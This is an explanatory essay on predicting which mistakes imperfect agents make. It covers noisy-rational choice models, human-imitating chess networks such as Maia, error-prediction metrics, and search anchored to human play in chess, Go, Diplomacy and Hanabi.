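# Predicting the mistakes of imperfect agents by modeling how they think

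## Why a goal does not tell you which mistake an agent will make

People predict one another mostly by working out what the other person wants. A driver who signals left wants to turn left, and a chess player wants to win. The same method works on animals and computer programs, and economists, psychologists and AI researchers have expressed it mathematically. It works best on agents that act well. When an agent acts badly, we can tell from its goal that the action was a mistake and how bad it was, but usually not why the agent made that mistake rather than another equally bad one. To predict which mistake an agent will make, we need to know something about how it thinks or have many records of what similar agents did.

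A well-known chess game between Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, and the program Deep Fritz, played in Bonn on 27 November 2006, illustrates the problem. Fritz had just captured a rook on f8 with its knight and was threatening checkmate by moving its queen to h7. According to ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006), Kramnik could have moved his king and reached a forced draw. Instead he offered a trade of queens, got up to leave the stage, and was checkmated on the next move.

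Kramnik's goal rules out both the move he played and advancing his a-pawn, since either would allow the same mate, so the goal alone cannot predict which mistake he would make. The way a strong player sees the board may help predict it. Kramnik had two far-advanced pawns that only the white queen held back, so a queen trade looked winning. The trainer Alexander Roshal told ChessBase that a queen on h7 protected by a knight on f8 is an extremely rare mating pattern, and that Kramnik would have seen the threat instantly with the knight on g5 or f6. Shahade (2006), in *Kramnik Misses Mate in One*, noted that players find backward knight moves hard to see. These explanations all came after the game, and Kramnik himself had none. He had calculated the line repeatedly since his 29th move and did not feel tired. But a grandmaster commenting in Bonn missed the same mate, so the mistake was probably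 not just a momentary lapse by Kramnik.

### Predicting from the goal

Goal-based prediction means predicting that an agent will take the action that best serves its goal. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, illustrated this with a chess computer. The best programs of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, and tracing the electrical signals would have been hopeless. An opponent could still predict the machine's moves fairly well by assuming it would play the best move, given the rules, the aim of the game and the information it had.

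This works because competent agents have little room to differ. If only one move avoids defeat, a program that examines millions of positions and a person who recognizes a familiar pattern will both play it, and the predictor can ignore their differences. The method works only if the predictor knows what the agent wants and what information it has, the situation has a clear best action, and the predictor is good enough to find it.

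Dennett acknowledged that lapses are "in principle unpredictable from this stance". He thought that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information or wanted something else, and only then doubt its rationality. The philosopher Stephen Stich disagreed. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over the wrong change. Stich argues that people would first assume the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. Stich is surely right about that, but knowing that the boy is bad at sums only tells us that an error is likely, not whether he will hand back two cents too few or ten too many.

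### Adding noise to the goal

The standard repair is to keep the goal and allow for slips. Under the noisy-rational rule, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule, an action becomes exponentially less likely the worse it is:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of action a to the agent, the sum runs over every available action b, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best one. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of random choice in reward inference, the study of how to infer what someone wants from their behavior.

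The rule comes from choice theory. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a modern version of the derivation. Suppose the ratio P(a)/P(b) depends only on the difference in value between a and b, through some function ψ. With a third option c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between a and b and d₂ is the difference between b and c. If better actions must also be more likely, ψ must be exponential, which gives the formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another derivation, in which the agent has to spend energy to find out which option is best.

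The problem starts in the first step of the derivation, which assumes that only the difference in value between actions matters. Two actions of equal value must then get equal probability, whatever β is.

This family of rules describes fairly well how often people make mistakes. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. An error was any move that threw away a win or draw the player could have forced. The paper's model, a relative of the noisy-rational rule, makes a player c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given error. Its curves followed the data closely, with c near 15 for amateurs on an internet server and near 100 for tournament players. When half the legal moves are errors, these values give an error rate of about 6 percent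 for the amateurs and 1 percent for the tournament players.

The model gives every error in a position the same probability, so it cannot predict which one a player will make. Anderson and colleagues also found several common positions in which stronger players made mistakes more often than weaker ones. This could not happen if greater skill were simply a larger β, because a larger β always makes the best move more likely.

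### A worked example

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020), which introduced the Maia models for predicting human chess moves, defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more. In an invented position with four legal moves, A, B, C and D, the last three are all blunders by this definition.

| Move | Chance of winning | People who choose it | Best-fitting noisy-rational rule |
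| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.45 | 40% | 22% |
| C | 0.45 | 4% | 22% |
| D | 0.20 | 6% | 6% |

The β that best fits these choices is about 5.4. If A has a weight of 1, the rule gives B and C a weight of exp(−5.4 × 0.15), or 0.44 each, and D a weight of exp(−5.4 × 0.40), or 0.12. Dividing each weight by the total, about 2, gives the last column.

The rule correctly predicts that half the people blunder, and how many make the worst blunder. But people choose B ten times as often as C, and the rule has to predict an even split because the two moves have the same value. Changing β cannot fix this, and neither can replacing the exponential with another function that depends only on a move's value.

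Log loss measures the failure. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Giving each move 25 percent scores 1.39 nats here. The noisy-rational rule scores about 1.18, and a predictor that uses the human frequencies as its probabilities scores 1.01. Nearly all of the gap between 1.18 and 1.01 comes from the split between B and C.

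Even a perfect predictor has a log loss above zero, because people in the same position do different things. The 1.01 is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that variation. (It is called a ceiling even though lower log loss is better.) A raw score is hard to interpret without this ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55 percent accuracy would be very good for predicting the direction of a stock price and very bad for predicting the motion of the Earth. The paper proposes dividing a theory's improvement over a naive guess by the largest improvement possible, a ratio it calls completeness. The rule in the example improves on the naive guess by 0.21 nats out of a possible 0.38, so it is a little over half complete. In the paper's data, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95 percent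 complete, while the best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adapts the ratio to theories whose parameters nobody has fitted to training data.

A noise ceiling also depends on the information the predictor has. If beginners nearly always chose B and experts nearly always chose A, a predictor given the player's rating could get well below 1.01. Estimating the ceiling also takes many observations of the same situation, and most chess positions beyond the opening occur only once.

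Log loss evaluates the whole spread of predicted probabilities. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the human played the model's most likely move. Because it depends only on that one move, it would not reveal the problem in this example at all. A is the most likely move under the noisy-rational rule, the true human frequencies and the assumption that people play the best move, so all three are right half the time. Learning anything about mistakes requires the error distribution, which is how often people make each possible mistake in a given situation.

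### Errors that repeat

The noisy-rational model can do worse on real behavior than on the invented example. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested it on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking and delivering soup together. The model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchen layouts, as measured by log loss.

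Laidlaw and Dragan argue that the rule treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The rule still predicts B on the fifth day, because it is based only on the person's goal of getting to the office. They changed the rule so that the random draw picks a whole way of behaving, which the person then keeps to. They also updated the prediction as each game went on. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's recorded games.

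A goal-based model can learn from observations that someone habitually takes route A, without a theory of why they prefer it. This is the best defense against the objection that goal-based prediction cannot handle consistent mistakes. But before the first observation, the model cannot predict that the person will take route A rather than another route of the same length. A blunder like Kramnik's happens only once, so there are no earlier instances for the model to learn from.

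### Other ways to tell B from C

Researchers have tried three main alternatives. The most direct is an imitation model, which they train on records of behavior to output what the agent did, without specifying how the agent chose. Given enough games, such a model will learn that people like B. But Laidlaw and Dragan note that imitation requires a lot of data from the setting in question, and that what a model learns in one environment may not carry over to another.

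A process model instead describes the steps or memory limits that lead an agent to an action. Suppose move B captures a pawn and move C retreats a knight into a corner. A process model might describe players as looking at captures first and stopping at the first one that seems safe. That model predicts B over C, even in positions nobody has recorded. If players don't choose that way, the model will be wrong in new positions too.

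A model can also keep the agent's goal but limit how much the agent thinks, searches or remembers before it acts, an approach called bounded computation. In chess, the natural thing to limit is tree search. A program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then estimates how good each final position is and works backward to choose a move, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Stockfish, a leading chess program, searches this way and scores positions with fast rules; Leela, another, uses a neural network to judge positions and steer the search. If the punishment for taking the pawn with B comes five moves later, a player who searches only three moves deep will rate B above A, despite wanting to win as much as ever.

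Chess websites commonly weaken their programs by capping search depth. A program weakened this way may lose as often as a weak human, but it does not necessarily make the same mistakes. When Kramnik blundered, he missed a mate that was a single reply away while he was calculating lines many moves longer. Even a very shallow search would have found the mate, so limited depth does not explain his mistake.

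### The same mistakes or the same reasoning

This leaves open how much of the agent a good predictor has to reproduce. Behavioral equivalence means giving the same outputs as the agent, with the same frequencies, in the same situations. Algorithmic fidelity also requires the same kind of internal steps. Stich retells Dennett's thought experiment about a woman, Mary, and two robots built to act like her. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that model Mary's. The other, Sally, takes the same actions using a different computational strategy, and its delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett held that this difference does not matter for predicting everyday actions. It does matter a good deal for predicting mistakes, because a robot with the wrong errors is not behaviorally equivalent to Mary.

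In the four-move position, an engineer could easily correct Sally's errors to match Mary's while leaving a different computation inside, because a table of four numbers is enough. No table is long enough to do this for all of chess, let alone for everything a person might say. Some people argue that a predictor in these larger domains would tend to run something like the agent's own reasoning. The question for real predictors, too, is whether predicting errors well requires reproducing the agent's computation (algorithmic fidelity) or only matching its behavior (behavioral equivalence).

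Predicting an agent's mistakes matters for AI because language models learn to predict text that people wrote, including the mistakes, and whatever a model has to compute to do that becomes part of what it can do. It also matters for deciding how far to trust such a system in unfamiliar situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on what anyone can infer from an agent's past behavior alone about its next actions in those situations.

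## Maia: predicting chess moves at each level of skill

Online chess suits the study of human error because servers record every move of millions of games, and because each player has a rating that measures skill. Under the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the score the stronger one should expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

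Here D is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. Ratings change after every game, and change more when the result is surprising. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the games for most of the work below, uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2. In 2020 its average rating was 1525, with about one player in twenty below 1000 and one in ten above 2000.

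Ratings depend only on results, and not on the mistakes behind them.

### Weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who introduced Maia, first checked whether a weakened chess engine makes mistakes like a weak human does. They sorted Lichess games into bands 100 rating points wide, with both players in the same band, and drew 10,000 games from each of the nine bands between 1100 and 1900. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorize, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band. For each position, they compared the engine's move with the human's.

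Versions of Stockfish with their search capped at each depth from 1 to 15 matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, and every version matched 1900-rated players best. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions predicted moves best, which suggests that capping the depth doesn't make Stockfish play like a beginner. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, although they differ a good deal in strength. Oddly, depth 1 did better than depth 5.

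The likely reason is that Stockfish matches human moves mostly when the human finds a good move. With a lower depth cap, it misses some of those moves, and the errors it makes instead are seldom the ones humans make. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, likens the capped engine to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. This is evidence against search depth as a model of limited human thinking, though not against bounded computation in general. Stockfish at depth 3 considers almost every line three moves long, whereas people look at a few moves and follow some of them much further.

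Another way to weaken an engine is to use an earlier version of Leela. Leela learns by playing against itself, so copies of its network saved during training range from nearly random to superhuman play. The best of these copies matched 46 percent of human moves. But each copy predicted the moves of weak and strong players about equally well. One of middling strength matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so Leela apparently doesn't go through the same stages as people when it improves.

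### Training on human games

Maia is an imitation model that uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it to predict the move a human made rather than the move most likely to win. They trained nine separate networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each, enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman strength. Each network takes in the current position and the last six moves by each side and gives a probability to every legal move, and the most probable move counts as its prediction. Maia does no tree search because adding it lowered accuracy, though later researchers found a way of searching that raises it.

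| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, early in training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late in training | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

The lowest accuracy for any Maia was 46 percent, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equaled the best result for any other engine. Each Maia is most accurate for players near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band above, and its accuracy falls for players rated further above or below that peak.

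Maia 1100 predicts 1100-rated players better than 1900-rated players, which means weaker players have preferences of their own that a network can learn. CSSLab argues that these peaks count against the natural view that weak players choose the same good moves as strong ones but blunder at random more often. Suppose that 1100-rated players found the good move 60 percent of the time, that 1900-rated players found it 80 percent of the time, and that both otherwise picked at random. The good move would then be the most common move in both groups, so networks trained on either group would make the same predictions. Both networks would predict the 1900-rated players better, much as Stockfish does.

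The argument is sound, but it covers all moves and not just mistakes. Maia 1100's peak could come from how weaker players choose among good moves. The networks are also similar, with Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicting the same move in 65 percent of positions. Sorting the human moves by quality gives better evidence about mistakes. Every model predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Maia is more accurate than Leela at almost every level of quality, including blunders. According to CSSLab, when a player makes a gross error such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 percent of the time. A typical position has well over twenty legal moves, so a random guess would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Some blunders can therefore be predicted from the position and the player's approximate strength, without an explicit theory of how the player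 thinks. The blunders that Maia misses may be partly random, or may follow patterns it did not learn.

### Predicting that a mistake is coming

An easier task is to predict whether the next move will be a blunder, without predicting the move itself. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network for this on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50 percent. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7 percent of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and an engine's assessment of the position raised this to 71.7 percent. The best of their baselines, which were simpler statistical methods, reached 63.0 percent with the same information.

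They also took positions that had come up more than ten times and predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who faced each one had blundered. Their best network reached 76.9 percent accuracy. Grouping players probably makes the task easier by averaging out some of the chance in any single decision. Positions that recur this often come almost entirely from the opening or the end of the game, so the result is weak evidence about the middlegame.

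McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried using Maia's move predictors to predict blunders, but the specialized networks far outperformed them. If Maia's probabilities were right, anyone with an engine to identify the blunders could add up the probabilities of those moves to get the chance that the player errs. Maia may have done worse partly because it had no access to the clock, and partly because it was trained to predict all moves, most of which are not blunders, while blunders made up half of the specialized network's training data.

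Anderson and colleagues used their solved endgames to compare how well three kinds of information predict errors: the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player and the time left. Their main measure of difficulty, blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are errors. On a balanced set of 600,000 decisions, blunder potential alone predicted errors with 73 percent accuracy, and adding what the opponent could do next raised this to 75 percent. The players' ratings alone gave 55 percent, and the time left alone gave 53 percent. Neither improved on the 75 percent when added to the measures of difficulty.

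Raising blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left erred less often in positions where 40 percent of possible moves were errors than players rated 1800 with most of a minute left did in positions where 80 percent were. Anderson and colleagues also showed 720 chess players pairs of positions and asked in which one White had erred. The players were right 69 percent of the time. The model, which used almost no information about chess beyond the counts of good and bad moves, was right 79 percent of the time.

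Skill still matters despite these figures. Blunder potential varies widely across endgames, from positions with only one bad move to positions with only one good move, and a factor that varies more will tend to predict more. When Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, using 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each, rating alone predicted errors with 62 percent accuracy and time alone with 54 percent. The link between time and errors can also mislead. Players who spent longer on a move made more errors, presumably because they did not know what to do.

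Blunder potential predicts fairly well when people will make mistakes, even though it is based on the rules and goal of the game and contains no information about human thinking. But it cannot distinguish one mistake from another, so it does not solve the original problem of predicting which mistake a person will make.

It also misses whatever makes some positions harder for people than for machines. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as even. After adjustment for the players' ratings, many of these positions favored one side in human games, typically by about two percentage points. Park found that the same sides were favored in games from a separate set of accounts, and that the side doing worse took longer over its moves. Part of this may come from players steering toward openings they know well, a possibility that data from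 ordinary games cannot rule out. If the positions themselves are responsible, even a perfectly accurate engine score leaves out something about difficulty that a predictor of human results would need.

### One model for every rating

The nine original Maia networks were trained separately, and their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. In the same position, one network may predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again, though people rarely improve that way. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' rating bands as inputs. With this method, called skill conditioning, a user can change the rating to make the same network imitate a different level of player. The rating affects which features of the position the network gives weight to when it predicts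 a move.

Maia-2 averaged 53.3 percent accuracy across three broad skill groups, against 51.4 percent for the best single Maia. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because nobody would use one Maia for all players. Compared with whichever original network did best in each group, the gains were 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 points. The full set of probabilities improved more clearly. Tang and colleagues report that perplexity, the exponential of log loss, fell from 4.67 for the best original Maia to 4.07 for Maia-2, which is a drop in log loss from roughly 1.54 to 1.40 nats. Maia-2 also gave the moves people played a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, and the difference was larger for blunders than for the best moves.

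The predictions also became smoother. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 1 percent of positions for the original Maias and 27 percent for Maia-2. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, and changing only the opponent's rating did so in up to 6 percent. A smoother model is not necessarily more accurate. As the previous section described, stronger players do worse than weaker ones in a few common endgames, and a model that forced the probability of the correct move to rise with rating would get those wrong. Tang and colleagues chose a design that encourages smoothness without requiring it.

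*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version, Maia-3, which is built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and learns how the squares relate given the pieces on the board. With 79 million parameters, it predicted 57.1 percent of human moves on a test set of 884,049 positions from fast games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0 percent, and the original Maias scored 51.6 percent when each player was matched to the model closest to their rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, did better than both, at 53.7 percent.

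Part of the recent progress comes from giving the models the moves that led up to a position. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current board, so this history would add little to a purely goal-based predictor. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 was given the previous seven positions, and that giving it 31 brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a small model that uses the last 20 moves and the clock. Adding the moves alone raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 52.9 percent. Earlier moves presumably help because they are evidence of what the players were planning and what kind of players they are.

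Nobody knows how much higher these figures can go, because most middlegame positions occur too rarely for anyone to measure the noise ceiling. Tang and colleagues expect that ceiling to be far below 100 percent.

### Why the most likely move is rarely a blunder

Otter correctly predicted 55.2 percent of moves in its own test, which used slower games than Maia-3's test. It did worst on players rated below 1100, at 49.5 percent, and best on those rated 1900 to 1999, at 57.4 percent. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically under-predicts blunders, and considers this a limitation of all earlier models of human chess as well.

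In the four-move position from the previous section, half the players blunder, but the sound move A is still the most common choice. A model that names the most likely move would therefore always name A and never predict a blunder, even if its probabilities were exactly right. This happens wherever mistakes are spread over several moves while the players who get it right all play the same one. It affects weak players most, since they make more mistakes and spread them more widely.

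Kumar S also blames the training, in which rare events like blunders carry little weight. This could explain why a small network learns them poorly, but imitation doesn't have to underestimate them. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, for rare moves as well as common ones. Otter's predictions contain at least some of the information about errors, since the human's move was among its five most probable moves 91 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time even for the weakest players. Reporting only the top move discards most of that information. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticizes move-matching accuracy because it doesn't measure whether a model captures how much human choices vary.

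### Averaging away individual errors

Taking the most likely move also changes how well a model plays. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* warns users that each Maia is stronger than the players it learned from, and compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Suppose ten players each find the right move in 60 percent of positions and make different mistakes in the rest. In a typical position, six choose the right move and the other four each choose a different wrong move. A model that always plays the most common choice will nearly always be right, although each player is wrong 40 percent of the time.

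Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. Say that k players face the same positions equally often, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A perfect imitator of the whole group learns the average of these:

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, which cannot exceed that of the best player. To do better, it has to favor the more likely moves. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it nearly always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

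Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks similar to language models on written records of Lichess games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders. But the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were less varied, and their measurements on common positions support this.

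Voting removes only the mistakes that players make separately. If six of the ten players take the same poisoned pawn, the model will take it every time. Shared mistakes like this are also the ones Maia can predict. Voting also can't supply abilities that the network lacks. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maias seem to outplay the players they imitate, while Maia 1900 is hundreds of rating points weaker than 1900-rated players. They suspect that stronger players plan further ahead, which may be hard for a network to imitate without search. An imitator can therefore predict about half the moves at both ends of the scale and still be too strong at the low end and too weak at the high end.

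Mistakes that cancel out in a crowd may still be predictable for the person who makes them. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained Maia 1900 further on the games of individual players, some of whom had played more than 20,000. Accuracy on each player's new games rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, with gains for every quality of move, from good ones to serious blunders. Given a player's moves from 100 games, the personal models could also identify that player from 400 candidates 98 percent of the time, and they could identify players from their mistakes alone.

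That approach needs thousands of games per person. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from players who resemble the new one and gains more than 1.9 points from 20 games. A predictor given only a player's rating can't account for these personal habits, so its best possible score is lower than that of a predictor given the player's identity.

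## Search held close to human play in Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi

Maia 1900 plays worse than the people it imitates, perhaps because it does not plan ahead. Networks that imitate top Go players also fall short of them, reaching only a middling expert level on Go servers, according to Jacob and colleagues.

Programs that learn to plan by playing against themselves can beat any human, but they often choose moves that people would not. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, ranging in strength from strong amateur to superhuman. These matched about 35 to 43 percent of professionals' moves, while a network that only imitated professionals matched 57.8 percent.

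Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their programs search for good moves but pay a penalty for straying from human play.

### The trade-off between value and human likeness

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Let τ be a policy learned by imitating people, which Jacob and colleagues call the anchor, and let π be the policy that the search will produce. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from τ:

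D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are rare under τ. If π ever uses an action that τ rules out, the divergence is infinite. The search looks for the policy that maximizes expected value minus a multiple of this divergence:

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and λ sets the price of being unlike a human.

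For a single agent, this problem has an exact solution. Suppose we shift a tiny amount of probability from action a to action b. Per unit shifted, expected value changes by Q(b) − Q(a), and the penalty changes by λ times the difference between log(π(b)/τ(b)) and log(π(a)/τ(a)). At the best policy no shift can help, so the two changes must cancel for every pair of actions. This means that Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) is the same number for every action. Solving for π(a), and scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, gives

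π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ)

Moves A, B and C from the four-move chess position had winning chances of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45. Suppose an imitation network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, A's advantage of 0.15 multiplies its weight by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, relative to the other two. The weights become 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06.

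| Setting | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human anchor, λ very large | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Human anchor, λ = 0.3 | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| Human anchor, λ = 0.1 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Human anchor, λ = 0.03 | 97% | 2% | under 1% |
| Uniform anchor, λ = 0.1 | 69% | 15% | 15% |

As λ increases, the policy shifts from choosing the best move to matching the imitation policy. B and C have the same value, so their relative probability depends only on the human anchor, which keeps B seven times as likely as C at every λ. The noisy-rational rule would make them equally likely.

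If the anchor gives every action the same probability, τ drops out of the formula, leaving the noisy-rational rule with β = 1/λ. That rule is therefore the special case in which the predictor has no information about which actions people favor. The formula improves on it only by adding human records, which account entirely for the preference for B over C.

### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind Leela and KataGo, which explores one line of play at a time. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. A network estimates who is winning there, and the program averages that estimate into the value of every move along the line. The score of a move is

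Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here n(a) is how many times the search has tried move a, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The second term is a bonus for moves that humans often play, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more. After 50 of these lines, called playouts, each move's share of the playouts becomes its predicted probability.

Jacob and colleagues relied on an earlier proof that this procedure approximately solves the penalized problem above, but with the direction of the divergence reversed. With 50 playouts, λ is about c/7. Increasing c therefore keeps the search closer to the anchor, while adding playouts at the same c lets it move further away.

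They added this search to three of the original Maias and to a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the percentage of human moves each version predicted.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
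| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting gained 1.1 points for 1900-rated players and 0.7 for Go professionals. The gain for 1100-rated players was 0.2, which is small even compared with the standard errors of about 0.1. Log loss also improved, from 1.440 to 1.418 nats for 1900-rated players and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go professionals, so search improved the whole distribution of predictions as well as the top choice.

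Search improved prediction modestly but made the programs much stronger. With c = 2, Maia 1900 with search scored 88 percent against Maia 1900 without it, and the Go network improved by about as much. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people, so they could not show that Maia 1900 with search plays at a 1900 level.

### Why search had seemed to hurt

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their co-authors had reported the opposite in the original Maia paper. Adding 10 playouts to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and further playouts made no difference.

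Jacob and colleagues blame the settings, which came from a standard engine and were meant for winning games. They reversed the result by changing how much the search could overrule the human policy, not by searching less, since they used five times as many playouts. In their results for 1100-rated players, search with c = 5 raised accuracy slightly, while c = 0.5 lowered it by 3.7 points. Search with c = 1 helped with 1900-rated players and hurt with 1100-rated ones.

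So whether search helps depends on how closely it is held to human play and on who is being predicted. Search can still lower accuracy in newer models. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* added tree search to versions of Maia-2 adapted to 16 world champions and found that the models matched fewer of the champions' moves. But search brought the models closer to the champions' styles, as measured by a metric related to KL divergence that compares whole distributions.

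### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. On every turn they write secret orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at once. A unit can support another player's attack, and players rarely win without such support. An agent that has learned only from playing itself may do badly among humans because it has learned to rely on allies following conventions that no human uses.

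Ordinary tree search doesn't work when everyone moves at once, because the value of an order depends on orders nobody has seen yet. Jacob and colleagues devised an algorithm for this case called piKL-hedge. For each player, it draws up to 30 likely actions from the imitation policy, then simulates the turn several hundred times. In each simulation, it calculates how well each action would have done on average against the other players' choices in earlier simulations. It then resets each player's probabilities with a formula that approaches the one derived above. The agent uses the average of these probabilities over all simulations to predict the other players and plan its own move.

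They tested the algorithm on the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. Two earlier agents, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for doing well), matched only 29.1 and 37.8 percent of human orders, even though the second had started from networks trained on human games.

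Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone, but it used the predictions to play well. With a slight pull toward human play (λ = 0.001), the agent took 53 percent of the points against six imitators, compared with about 46 percent for search without that pull. An equal share would be 14 percent. The pull made the agent stronger as well as more human, probably because planning around other players works better when the agent predicts their moves accurately.

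### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other hints and try to play cards of five colors in ascending order, for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

In an appendix, Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online site. It matched 63.6 percent of human moves, while search without an anchor matched 25.3 percent. Anchored search with λ = 10 matched slightly more than imitation, but the difference was within the margin of error. (λ is larger here because the values are in points rather than chances of winning.) When two copies played together, the imitation policy averaged 8.8 points and anchored search averaged 15.2, close to the 15.9 average in the human games. With λ = 0.5, the average rose to 23.1, but the share of human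 moves matched fell to 56.0 percent.

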